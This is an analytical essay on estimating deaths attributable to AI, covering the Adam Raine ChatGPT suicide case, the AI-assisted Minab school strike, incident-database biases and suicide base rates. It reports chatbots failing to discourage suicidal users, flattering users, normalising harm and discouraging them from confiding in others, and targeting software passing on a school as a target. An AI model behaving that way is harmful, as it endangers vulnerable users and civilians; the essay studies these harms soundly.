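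His breach of the terms may matter for liability, but it has no bearing on whether he would have lived without the chatbot. His earlier risk factors raise the chance that he would have died anyway, but they don't rule out the chatbot as a cause, because an existing illness and harmful advice can both be necessary for the same death. The 100 referrals suggest that some of ChatGPT's replies may have protected him, though a harmful reply at a decisive moment could still have caused his death.

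The exchange about leaving a sign is the family's best evidence that the chatbot made a difference, because it includes a particular reply and shows how a different one could have led to a rescue. Here too, the judgment depends on what the chatbot is compared with. His chances might have been considerably better with a chatbot that urged him to let someone find out. Without any chatbot, he might have left the sign, or he might have confided in nobody.

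Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide*, an opinion article, argues that nobody understands suicide well enough to blame a chatbot. It cites a literature review in which about half of the people who died by suicide had denied any such intent in the preceding week or month. It says that blaming the chatbot amounts to claiming that the person's hopelessness would have "evaporated" without it. But attribution requires only that the person would have survived that night without the chatbot, even if still in despair. The difficulty of predicting suicide is a good reason to distrust any confident verdict, including that ChatGPT made no difference.

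The Naranjo scale wasn't designed for cases like this, but on it the case scores 2 points for timing and 1 for objective confirmation of the death. If the other unanswered questions count as zero, the grade depends on whether something else could have caused the death. If an assessor accepts OpenAI's account, in which other causes could have been enough on their own, the total is 2, or "possible". If the assessor rules those causes out, the total is 5, or "probable". The sealed transcripts and his medical history would help an assessor choose between these grades.

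Dates can rule out some explanations. Ezell and colleagues discuss an update that made GPT-4o, the model he used, excessively flattering. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, two weeks after he died, so it cannot have contributed to his death. The family's complaint about GPT-4o has to be based on how the earlier version behaved.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general have since sued OpenAI, all on 14 October 2026, and that private plaintiffs filed other suits that week. The state suits share the same lawyers and contain large identical passages, so they are not eight independent assessments of what ChatGPT does to people. They are also allegations, and don't establish what caused Adam Raine's death. His death clearly belongs in a count of implicated deaths, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether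 it is attributable to AI.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, according to the American broadcaster KEYT.

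American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and can suggest targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

Early accounts of the strike on an Iranian school suggested that AI was not to blame. Unnamed officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that the site had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over many years. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed analysts who had missed changes in satellite images or failed to record the school. He argued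 that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have found the school.

Later reports said AI had played a part. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), relayed American reporting from September that Pentagon investigators blamed the strike on the school on flawed intelligence, old images and over-reliance on AI. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main military database. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Bloomberg's sources, cited by EconoTimes, said the school was among the sites Maven recommended for attack that day. Specialists in preventing civilian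 harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

The two sets of accounts conflict less than they seem to. The officials who cleared AI were talking about the source of the false label, and nobody has shown that Maven created it. The later reports are about how Maven passed the label on and some people trusted the result. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, a recommendation can still be a cause of a human's decision.

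Maven is implicated under the AI Incident Database's test if the Bloomberg account is accurate and the recommendation influenced the strike. Whether the deaths are attributable to Maven depends on what planners would have done without it. A July letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) refers to "preselected lists" of verified targets that included the school. If the site was already due for attack that morning, planners without Maven would probably have hit it too. But Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Slower planning might have given reviewers time to check the school or delayed the strike to another day, and a strike when the building was empty would have spared the children.

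Maven's failure to flag the old data raises the same question as the sepsis alarm that didn't go off. If staff skipped checks because they expected Maven to make them, using Maven may have caused these deaths. If they would have skipped the checks anyway, its failure to flag the data made no difference.

Several human failures may also pass the but-for test. The school might have survived if someone had put the 2019 note in the main database, or if the civilian-harm specialists had reviewed the site. All the deaths could be attributable to each of these failures, so they can't be split into one share for Maven and another for the people who used it. A researcher who added the deaths attributable to bad intelligence to those attributable to AI would count the same children twice.

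The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, according to KEYT. An official told KEYT that the findings were delayed because the failures went back years and needed further examination. On 23 October EconoTimes reported that the Pentagon had not published them or announced a release date. The most useful evidence would be Maven's logs and the target lists from before the war, which would show whether planners had scheduled the strike before the recommendation appeared and what they checked afterwards.

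For now, the 157 deaths the UN counted at Minab should be counted as implicated deaths. An analyst who thought there was a 30 percent chance that they would not have happened without Maven could record 47 attributable deaths. Adding up such estimates over many cases would give a sensible expected total, but the estimate for Minab alone would be misleading, because the true figure is probably close to either zero or 157.

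## Turning reported incidents into rates

An investigator can judge only reported deaths. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass through before it appears in a public incident database. Suppose a hospital's triage program ranks a patient too low and he dies waiting. Someone has to notice that the death may have been avoidable (detection) and connect it with the program (attribution). Someone has to write this down and keep the record (recording), and the record has to reach a person willing to report it (disclosure). A database then has to find the report (capture), and the death has to fit the database's definition of an incident, such as the AI Incident Database's but-for rule (scope).

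A death has to pass all six stages to appear, so the chances multiply. The percentages in this comparison are invented.

| Stage | Pedestrian killed by a driverless car | Patient ranked too low by a triage program |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 50% |
| Attribution | 95% | 20% |
| Recording | 100% | 50% |
| Disclosure | 95% | 10% |
| Capture | 95% | 50% |
| Scope | 100% | 80% |
| Appears in the database | 86% | 0.2% |

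If the same number of people died in each way, the database would contain about 430 pedestrians for every patient.

Real percentages for these stages are scarce. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) looked for 1,901 AI incidents in companies' filings with the American securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of them. Such filings only have to cover what matters to investors, so a company may have admitted an incident elsewhere. Individuals also have reasons to stay silent. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which combines official records of air accidents, cites interviews in which pilots in Greece said that fear of blame and career damage kept them from reporting incidents.

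According to Mengesha and colleagues, databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events that obviously involve AI and happen to English-speaking people with the means to complain. Slow harms are the most likely to be missing. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that the databases they used define an incident as a single event, so a harm that builds up over months or years rarely appears in them.

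### Three times the reports, a lower rate

The number of reports in a year is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm rate × chance that a harm is reported

In this invented example, a chatbot's users double, it becomes safer, and journalists start paying more attention to it.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 20 million | × 2 |
| Attributable deaths per million users | 10 | 7.5 | × 0.75 |
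| Attributable deaths | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Share of deaths reported | 10% | 20% | × 2 |
| Reports | 10 | 30 | × 3 |

The reports triple even though the death rate falls by a quarter. Dividing by the number of users still shows a misleading 50% rise, from 1 report per million users in the first year to 1.5 in the second. The analyst also needs to know how the chance that a death is reported changed. If that chance stays the same, it cancels out when one year's rate is divided by the other's, which is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals.

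Mandatory reporting helps keep the chance that an incident is reported stable. American companies must report certain crashes of driverless cars to the federal road-safety regulator, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of reports nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles.

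The mileage is the weak part of this calculation, because the researchers estimated it from an industry group's figures and milestones publicised by Waymo, the largest operator. The estimate has a fair amount of room for error, since the rate would still have fallen as long as the true figure for 2025 was at least about 108 million miles. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that some crash reports contain unverified information and that several reports can describe the same crash. Most of these crashes damaged property without injuring anyone, so the lower rate doesn't show that deaths per mile fell.

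### Volunteers and news feeds

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in articles. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to come across, and human editors then decide whether they qualify. The number of reports can change for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) attribute a drop in reports in 2022 to limits in data collection, and warn that nobody can work out the total number of incidents from the database.

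The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify the AI-related groups as incidents, as hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) or as neither. Another model compares each new incident with the ten most similar entries and determines whether to merge them. The OECD changed the method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries to match, so a trend that crosses that date may partly reflect the change.

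The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate entry. This is a serious problem for counting deaths, because a suicide may reach the news when the family first speaks to a reporter, again when they sue, and again when the company settles. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had responded badly to someone at risk of self-harm. They found 8 matching entries in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and *composite* stories, which describe a pattern instead of a single event, there was one case left in 2024 and three cases, involving four people, in 2025.

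The AI Incident Database can instead undercount harms, because one entry may cover hundreds of instances. So the number of entries in either database is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. Anyone counting deaths has to read the entries and list the people who died.

The number of incidents also depends heavily on the database used. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository, which also covers algorithms and automation, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Li and colleagues left out the monitor because it is automated and defines incidents more broadly. Some researchers combine all three. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pools 9,705 entries without removing incidents that appear in more than one database. Allmendinger and colleagues screened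 and merged a later set into 9,001 distinct incidents.

### A test against California's collision reports

California requires every company testing driverless cars on its roads to report each collision within ten days, and to report its mileage every year. This gives researchers a rare chance to check news-based incident data against an official record. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the monthly number of driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database with the monthly number of collisions in California's reports. The paper says the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

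The correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for the delay in news coverage raised it to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

The researchers also sorted the months of each series into six phases, such as "rapid expansion" and "rare and mitigated". The two series were in the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds chance. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Here it is (15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7), or 0.062.

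In October 2023 Cruise stopped running its self-driving cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Its reported collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AI Incident Database didn't show this drop. Its average number of incidents was somewhat higher over the next six months than in the six months before, though the increase was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to press coverage.

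These results suggest that counting news stories is a poor way to track driverless-car risk, but part of the mismatch was unavoidable. The database's incidents come from several jurisdictions and aren't all collisions; one concerns a navigation app that directed drivers towards wildfires. The database also had no incidents in 54 percent of the months, a phase California's record never entered, so the two could have agreed in at most 46 percent of months.

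Small numbers also weaken the correlation. Suppose California averaged ten collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the database caught a random 6 percent of them. Its monthly count would usually be 0 or 1, and the expected correlation would be only about 0.37, even though the chance of a report never changed. The actual correlation is lower still, which is consistent with coverage that follows press attention, but it is weaker evidence of a problem than it first appears.

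The test is weak evidence about deaths. Most collisions are too minor to interest reporters, but a death caused by a driverless car would almost certainly make the news, so the database might miss nearly all collisions but hardly any deaths. The 0.123 also doesn't apply to chatbots or hospital software. Databases probably miss a larger share of those harms because they happen in private, but there is no official record to check this against.

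Abraham and colleagues could still tell from the entries, without looking at the official record, when Waymo and Cruise started driving in California and when Cruise left. Someone who knows an industry can learn from incident reports where a system is in use and how it fails, even if the monthly totals are nearly useless.

### Conversations about suicide

Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to know how many of these conversations per year involve the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or acts, or failing to discourage them.

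They first had a language model search the AI Incident Database. It found two matching entries in 2024, both about individual suicides, and assessed them as two harms. It found 12 in 2025 and assessed them as between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Of those 12, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were reports of safety tests in which testers got bad replies from chatbots, and three were composite entries.

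Two of the composites account for nearly the whole jump. One was about chatbot characters that appeared designed to promote various harms. The other was about OpenAI's statement of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, which is the wrong thing to count, since a user who shows such signs may get a good reply. Individual cases rose from two to six. The researchers don't draw a trend from a database when either year has fewer than three matches, so by that rule the search can't show an increase.

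For their main estimate, Mengesha and colleagues instead used figures on chatbot use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues combined ChatGPT's user numbers, the share of its users who are American and its share of chatbot web traffic to estimate that about 34 million Americans used some chatbot each week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. Applying the 0.15 percent to those totals gives about 51,000 people a week at the start and 365,000 at the end.

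| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in matching database entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot failed | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that failed | 60% | 33% |

By this estimate, the number of failing conversations rose to 1.7 times its earlier level, even though the risk of failure in any one conversation fell by almost half.

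However, Mengesha and colleagues assumed the failure share rather than measuring it. They assumed that chatbots failed in 60 percent of relevant conversations until July 2025, 20 percent during August and September, and 8 percent from October. The 33 percent is the average of these figures, weighted by the number of conversations in each period. A constant error in the 0.15 percent would change both figures in millions in the table by the same factor and leave the share unchanged. The apparent improvement therefore depends almost entirely on the three assumed percentages.

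The assumed percentages come from OpenAI's tests of successive ChatGPT models. The company chose test conversations that were likely to provoke bad replies, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Sixty percent is therefore probably much too high for ordinary conversations. If the real failure share was a tenth as large throughout, there were 240,000 failing conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, and the trend is unchanged.

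Some evidence supports the trend. OpenAI estimates that its October update reduced failing replies about self-harm by 65 percent in actual use, close to the assumed fall from 20 to 8 percent. But the assumed fall since GPT-4o, the older model that Adam Raine used, is from 60 to 8 percent, or 87 percent. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found only 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o. If the failure share fell by 52 percent in August 2025 and stayed there, the average for 2025 would be about 43 percent instead of 33.

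The biggest assumption is that the ChatGPT results apply to every other chatbot. OpenAI's share of use had fallen to around 60 percent by the end of 2025, and as of May 2026 Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. If a third of the relevant conversations in 2025 were with other companies' chatbots, and those chatbots still failed 60 percent of the time, the overall failure rate would be about 42 percent, or 48 percent if the clinicians' smaller estimate of the improvement is also right. Both figures are below 60 percent, so the failure rate would have fallen even under these fairly pessimistic assumptions. There might have been no fall if the other chatbots were much better than ChatGPT in 2024 and then got worse.

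An average over all users may also hide worsening outcomes for some. Most of the widely reported suicides in which chatbots allegedly played a part involve teenagers. Many teenagers use services such as Character.AI, whose characters tend to agree with the user and which grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for these services.

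The researchers ran a simulation to allow for errors in their estimates. It gave a 59 percent probability that use grew while the failure share fell, a 10 percent probability that both grew, and a 32 percent probability that the data were inconclusive. These figures are rough because the simulation treats errors in the two estimates as independent, although the researchers calculated the number of failures from the number of conversations.

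The 4 million failing conversations can't be converted into an estimate of deaths, because nobody knows how often a bad reply determines whether someone lives or dies.

### Estimating what no list contains

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called *capture-recapture*, can estimate how many deaths are missing from two lists. Suppose list A has 60 deaths and list B has 40, and 24 deaths are on both. B found 24 of A's 60 deaths, which is 40 percent. If B also found 40 percent of all deaths, its 40 deaths imply a total of 100:

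60 × 40 / 24 = 100

The two lists contain 76 different deaths between them, so about 24 are on neither.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a death more likely to be on the other. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* suggests that when several authorities independently record the same event, the overlaps could in principle show what aviation sources miss. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to synthetic, incomplete logs of AI agents' actions and sets six conditions for using it.

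AI incident databases violate the independence assumption because they are largely drawn from the same news. Suppose there were 400 deaths, of which 80 made the news. List A has 60 of those 80 and list B has 40. If the lists are independent samples of the reported deaths, 30 will be on both, and the formula gives 60 × 40 / 30 = 80. That is the right number of deaths in the news, but it misses the other 320. Adding a third database drawn from the same news wouldn't help.

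Poor matching causes the opposite error. If the analyst fails to match six of the 30 shared deaths because the two lists describe them differently, the overlap drops to 24 and the estimate rises to 100. Duplicates within a list also inflate the estimate, because they count the same death more than once.

A better second list would come from people who don't rely on the press, such as coroners who routinely check whether the dead person had been using a chatbot. Even then, a coroner might look harder after reading about a similar case, and a coroner's finding might make the news. Both would increase the overlap between the lists and make the estimate too low.

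### When publicity brings out old cases

A widely reported lawsuit, such as the one over Adam Raine's death, can lead other families to look through old conversations and reporters to look for similar stories. Suppose 40 deaths a month involve chatbots and 5 percent of them are reported, or 2 a month. Over two years, 912 deaths go unreported. Then a famous case raises the chance that a new death is reported to 20 percent, and 2 percent of the 912 older deaths also come to light. That month has 8 reports of new deaths and about 18 of old ones. Reports have risen from 2 to about 26, although the death rate has not changed.

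Research cited by *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* found that in aviation, too, news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while accidents became less frequent. The evidence for AI is weaker. In Abraham and colleagues' analysis of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos, an increase of one standard deviation in Google searches was associated with 88 percent more recorded incidents, but this result could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

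*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, also predicts that individual incidents will get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that growing under-reporting probably outweighs the effect of extra publicity, so a fall in reports doesn't prove that AI is safer. In *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), the OECD compares topics by their share of coverage, which avoids mistaking more AI news overall for more harm. But a topic's share can rise just because reporters have become interested in it.

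Sorting reports by date of death removes part of the distortion. In the example, the 18 old cases move to the months when those people died, leaving 8 in the month of the surge. That is still about three times the average for the earlier months, because new deaths have become more likely to be reported. To find out whether more people are dying, a researcher needs a source that records deaths whether or not anyone suspects AI, such as a national death register.

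## Comparing chatbot-linked suicides with the number expected

A national death register doesn't record who used a chatbot, so it can't show how many chatbot users died by suicide, let alone how many of them would have died anyway. But general suicide rates give a rough idea of how many suicides to expect among that many people. (Anyone thinking about suicide can get help now, by calling or texting 988 in the United States or through a local crisis line elsewhere.)

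OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If the users resemble the general population, the expected number among them is:

1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000 a year

These deaths would happen even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. If it raised or lowered the risk by 1 percent, there would be 1,080 more or fewer deaths a year, about 47 times the number LLMDeathCount had collected over three years. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) similarly argues that even marginal effects on individuals may be profound across a population.

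The 108,000 includes every suicide among users, whether or not a chatbot played any part, so it is no reason to dismiss the 23 reported deaths as a tiny share.

### Choosing the base rate

The illustrative rate of 9 is close to the real one. WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021* puts the number of suicides that year at 727,000, and IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives a rate of 8.9 per 100,000. That rate is age-standardised, meaning that WHO adjusted it to a standard mix of ages to make countries and years comparable. Dividing 727,000 by the roughly 7.9 billion people then alive gives a crude rate of 9.2. The two rates imply 106,800 and 110,400 expected deaths, and the difference of 3,600 is more than three times as large as a 1 percent effect.

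The choice of country matters much more. This table applies different suicide rates to all 1.2 billion users. The regional rates are WHO's for 2021, as reported in Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025), and the American rate is for 2024, from KFF's *Suicide Deaths* (2026).

| If users had the suicide rate of | Rate per 100,000 | Expected suicides a year |
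|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean | 4.0 | 48,000 |
| Western Pacific | 7.5 | 90,000 |
| Europe or South-East Asia | 10.1 | 121,200 |
| Africa | 11.5 | 138,000 |
| United States | 13.7 | 164,400 |

The expected number also depends on users' sex, because the world suicide rate is 12.3 for men and 5.6 for women. It is about 115,000 if 60 percent of users are men and about 99,000 if 60 percent are women.

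KFF gives American suicide rates by age of 5.7 per 100,000 among adolescents, 15.7 at ages 18 to 25 and 18.0 at ages 26 to 44. Suppose a companion app has 10 million adolescent users in the United States and 570 of them die by suicide in a year, the number their age group's rate predicts. The national rate of 13.7 would predict 1,370 deaths, so using it for comparison would make the app seem to have prevented 800.

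The base rates are uncertain. According to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, 97 of the 183 countries covered, with about 61 percent of the world's suicides, lack death records good enough to use directly, so WHO has to model their rates. Officials also record some suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent. A worldwide calculation can therefore give the rough size of the expected number, but it can't detect an effect of a few percent.

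### Sam Altman's 1,500 a week

In September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar calculation in an interview with Tucker Carlson (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He said that about 15,000 people die by suicide each week and about 10 percent of the world talks to ChatGPT, so about 1,500 of the people who die each week have been talking to it. With WHO's total for 2021 the figure would be 1,400, and with 1.2 billion users it would now be about 2,100.

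The 1,500 is an expected number, calculated by assuming that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the world's average rate. WHO's latest estimates cover 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so a rate taken from them can't reflect any effect of ChatGPT. The calculation would give the same answer whether ChatGPT had caused no deaths or thousands, so the 1,500 isn't an estimate of the deaths it caused.

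The calculation covers anyone who uses ChatGPT, including people who only asked it about spreadsheets, so the 1,500 isn't the number of preventable deaths either. Altman said of the users who died, "They probably talked about it," but he gave no evidence. Fortune (2025) then described the 1,500 as people with suicidal thoughts who may have spoken to the system before they died.

Estimating preventable deaths also requires the share of these people who told ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts and the share of those whom a better reply would have saved. If a third told ChatGPT and a better reply would have saved one in 20 of them, better replies would save 25 people a week, or 1,300 a year. Both shares are invented, and the real ones can't be calculated from a global suicide rate. The 1,500 also excludes anyone whom ChatGPT has already helped to stay alive.

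### OpenAI's 0.15 percent

OpenAI estimates from users' conversations that 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 1.2 billion users, that is 1.8 million people a week. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them attempted suicide, how many died, or whether ChatGPT made them better or worse.

Most of the 1.8 million users survive. At the illustrative suicide rate, about 2,100 users die by suicide in an average week. Even if all of them had been among that week's 1.8 million, they would make up about one in 870 of that group.

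Some of the 1.8 million may not be at risk. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms for its detection system to find a useful share of the real cases. Suppose 1,000 in every million users really show signs of planning or intent. A system that finds 80 percent of them, and wrongly flags only 0.07 percent of everyone else, would flag 800 people correctly and about 700 by mistake. Those 1,500 people would be 0.15 percent of the million users, and nearly half of them would be false alarms.

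The newsletter Platformer compared OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15 percent with a survey of Americans aged 18 to 25, in which 12.6 percent had seriously considered suicide during 2024. The survey covers thoughts over a year in one age group, while OpenAI's figure covers explicit planning or intent in one week at all ages. If the same people were flagged every week, the yearly share would stay at 0.15 percent, but if different people were flagged each week, it would be 52 × 0.15, or 7.8 percent. The figure therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI's users are more or less suicidal than other people.

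A later rise in the 0.15 percent figure would be just as hard to interpret. ChatGPT might be making users more distressed, more users who were already in distress might be confiding in it, or OpenAI might have changed its detection system. OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones.

### Who turns to a chatbot

If people in distress use chatbots more than other people do, a chatbot that harms nobody will still have more suicides among its users than the general rate predicts. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental-health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. The most common reason, chosen by 62 percent, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. About 31 percent said they couldn't afford professional help, although 71 percent of all respondents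 were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication.

The survey explains why distressed people might choose a chatbot, but it included only people with mental-health problems, so it can't show that they use chatbots more than others do. Better evidence comes from a large study, described in the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. People may also write to a chatbot most in their worst weeks. Heavy use shortly before a death would look much the same in the logs whether the chatbot deepened the crisis or the crisis led to the use.

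The bias can also favor chatbots. Many people use AI at work, and people with jobs generally have lower suicide rates than people without them. Severe depression can also make it hard to start a conversation, even with a chatbot. Age probably matters most. *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) gives a rate of 40.7 per 100,000 for American men aged 75 and older, nearly three times the national rate. If these men rarely use chatbots, a comparison that ignored age would make chatbots look protective.

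Small differences between ChatGPT's users and the general population can hide a real effect. Suppose that 5 percent of the population is at high risk, with ten times the suicide rate of everyone else. If the share among ChatGPT's users is 6 percent, the expected number of deaths rises from 108,000 to about 114,700, so a harmless chatbot would seem to cause about 6,700 deaths a year. If the share is 4 percent, it would seem to prevent about 6,700. To rule out a false effect of 1 percent, researchers would have to know the high-risk share to within about 0.16 percentage points.

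### Surveys and an emulated trial

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people and found that those who used generative AI every day had 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey measured AI use and depression at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

Perlis and colleagues tried to separate the two with target trial emulation, using three waves of a survey of American adults between June 2024 and January 2025. Of the 19,099 participants at the start, 15 percent used generative AI at least several times a week. The outcome was a later score on the PHQ-9, a nine-question scale of depressive symptoms that runs from 0 to 27. After adjustment, frequent users scored 0.18 points lower than other participants, with a 95 percent interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher.

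Frequent use therefore probably didn't make the average adult much more depressed over those months. Together with the survey, this is some evidence that depressed people use AI more, though the interval is also consistent with a small effect in either direction. Only 3,109 people, or 16 percent, returned for the follow-up. If people whose depression worsened were less likely to return, and this difference was larger among frequent users, the result would make AI look safer than it is. Weighting can correct for this only to the extent that the recorded characteristics predict who drops out.

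Even if 1 percent of frequent users got worse by 20 points and nobody else changed, the average would rise by only 0.2, well inside the interval. Perlis and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect differed between people, but they say vulnerable individuals could still be harmed. The study also counted any frequent use of generative AI as exposure, including use at work, so it provides little evidence about teenagers who confide in companion chatbots.

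Depression is only a surrogate outcome for suicide. At the American suicide rate, fewer than three suicides a year would be expected among all 19,099 people together, which is far too few to compare.

### Reports of harm and reports of rescue

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe AI has harmed them or someone close to them. The group's online form received 237 responses between August 2025 and February 2026, of which 185 were usable. In 95, people described their own experience, and in 90 that of a relative, partner or friend. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports. Eleven mentioned suicidal thoughts, and four, all second-hand, described a death by suicide.

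Four out of 185 is about 2 percent, but that isn't the risk of suicide among chatbot users, or even among users who become delusional. The form was for reporting harm, so the responses came only from people who believed harm had occurred. Nobody verified the reports or diagnoses, and nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported. Morrin and colleagues present their results as a preliminary signal and say the results don't show how common such harm is or what caused it.

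In the 86 reports that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI both introduced memory across chats and released the excessively flattering update to GPT-4o. Those changes could help explain the timing, but so could growth in the number of users. The form also opened in August 2025, and people whose trouble had begun in the preceding few months may have been the most likely to find it.

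But some users say a chatbot kept them alive. In a 2024 study by the education researcher Bethanie Maples and her colleagues, 3 percent of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 107 people rated staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges as a very or extremely important goal, and 61 percent of them said AI helped with this goal often or almost every time.

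In the same survey, over half of the participants had seen a chatbot normalise harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to others or reinforce an ungrounded belief. Among the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients in the past year, 90 percent had. People with recent suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as other participants but more harm. Only 3 percent of participants said their interactions were often or very often harmful.

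Such surveys have the opposite bias from the Human Line Project's form. People who died can't answer, and people who had a bad experience and stopped using chatbots may be less likely to sign up. A person who credits a chatbot with preventing their suicide also can't know what they would have done without it. They might have called a friend, or the worst of the crisis might have passed.

Most suicide attempts are not fatal, so a chatbot that prevents an attempt has usually not prevented a death. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues report in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* that an estimated 2.9 million Americans attempted suicide in 2024 and about 49,000 died, or roughly one death for every 60 people who made an attempt. At that ratio, stopping 1,000 people from attempting suicide would prevent about 17 deaths. At WHO's ratio of more than 20 attempts per death,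 it would prevent fewer than 50. Preventing the other attempts is still a large benefit, but it belongs in a count of injuries and suffering avoided.

### Comparing people with themselves

Researchers can deal with differences between users and non-users by comparing each person with themselves at another time. A *self-controlled case series*, a method often used to study vaccine side effects, includes only people who had the outcome. Researchers then check whether the outcome happened more often during exposed periods than at other times. Anything about a person that stays the same, such as a difficult childhood or a lifelong illness, can't distort the comparison.

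Suppose that researchers find 1,000 people who received treatment after a suicide attempt last year, each of whom used a chatbot heavily in 10 percent of the weeks. If heavy use had no effect, about 100 of the attempts should fall in those weeks. If 150 did, the risk ratio would be:

(150 / 10) / (850 / 90) = 1.59

Anything that changes over time can bias this comparison. A divorce, for example, could lead to both heavy chatbot use and a suicide attempt within the same month. Researchers can check the suicide risk in the weeks just before heavy use began. If it was already high, the crisis probably came before the heavy use.

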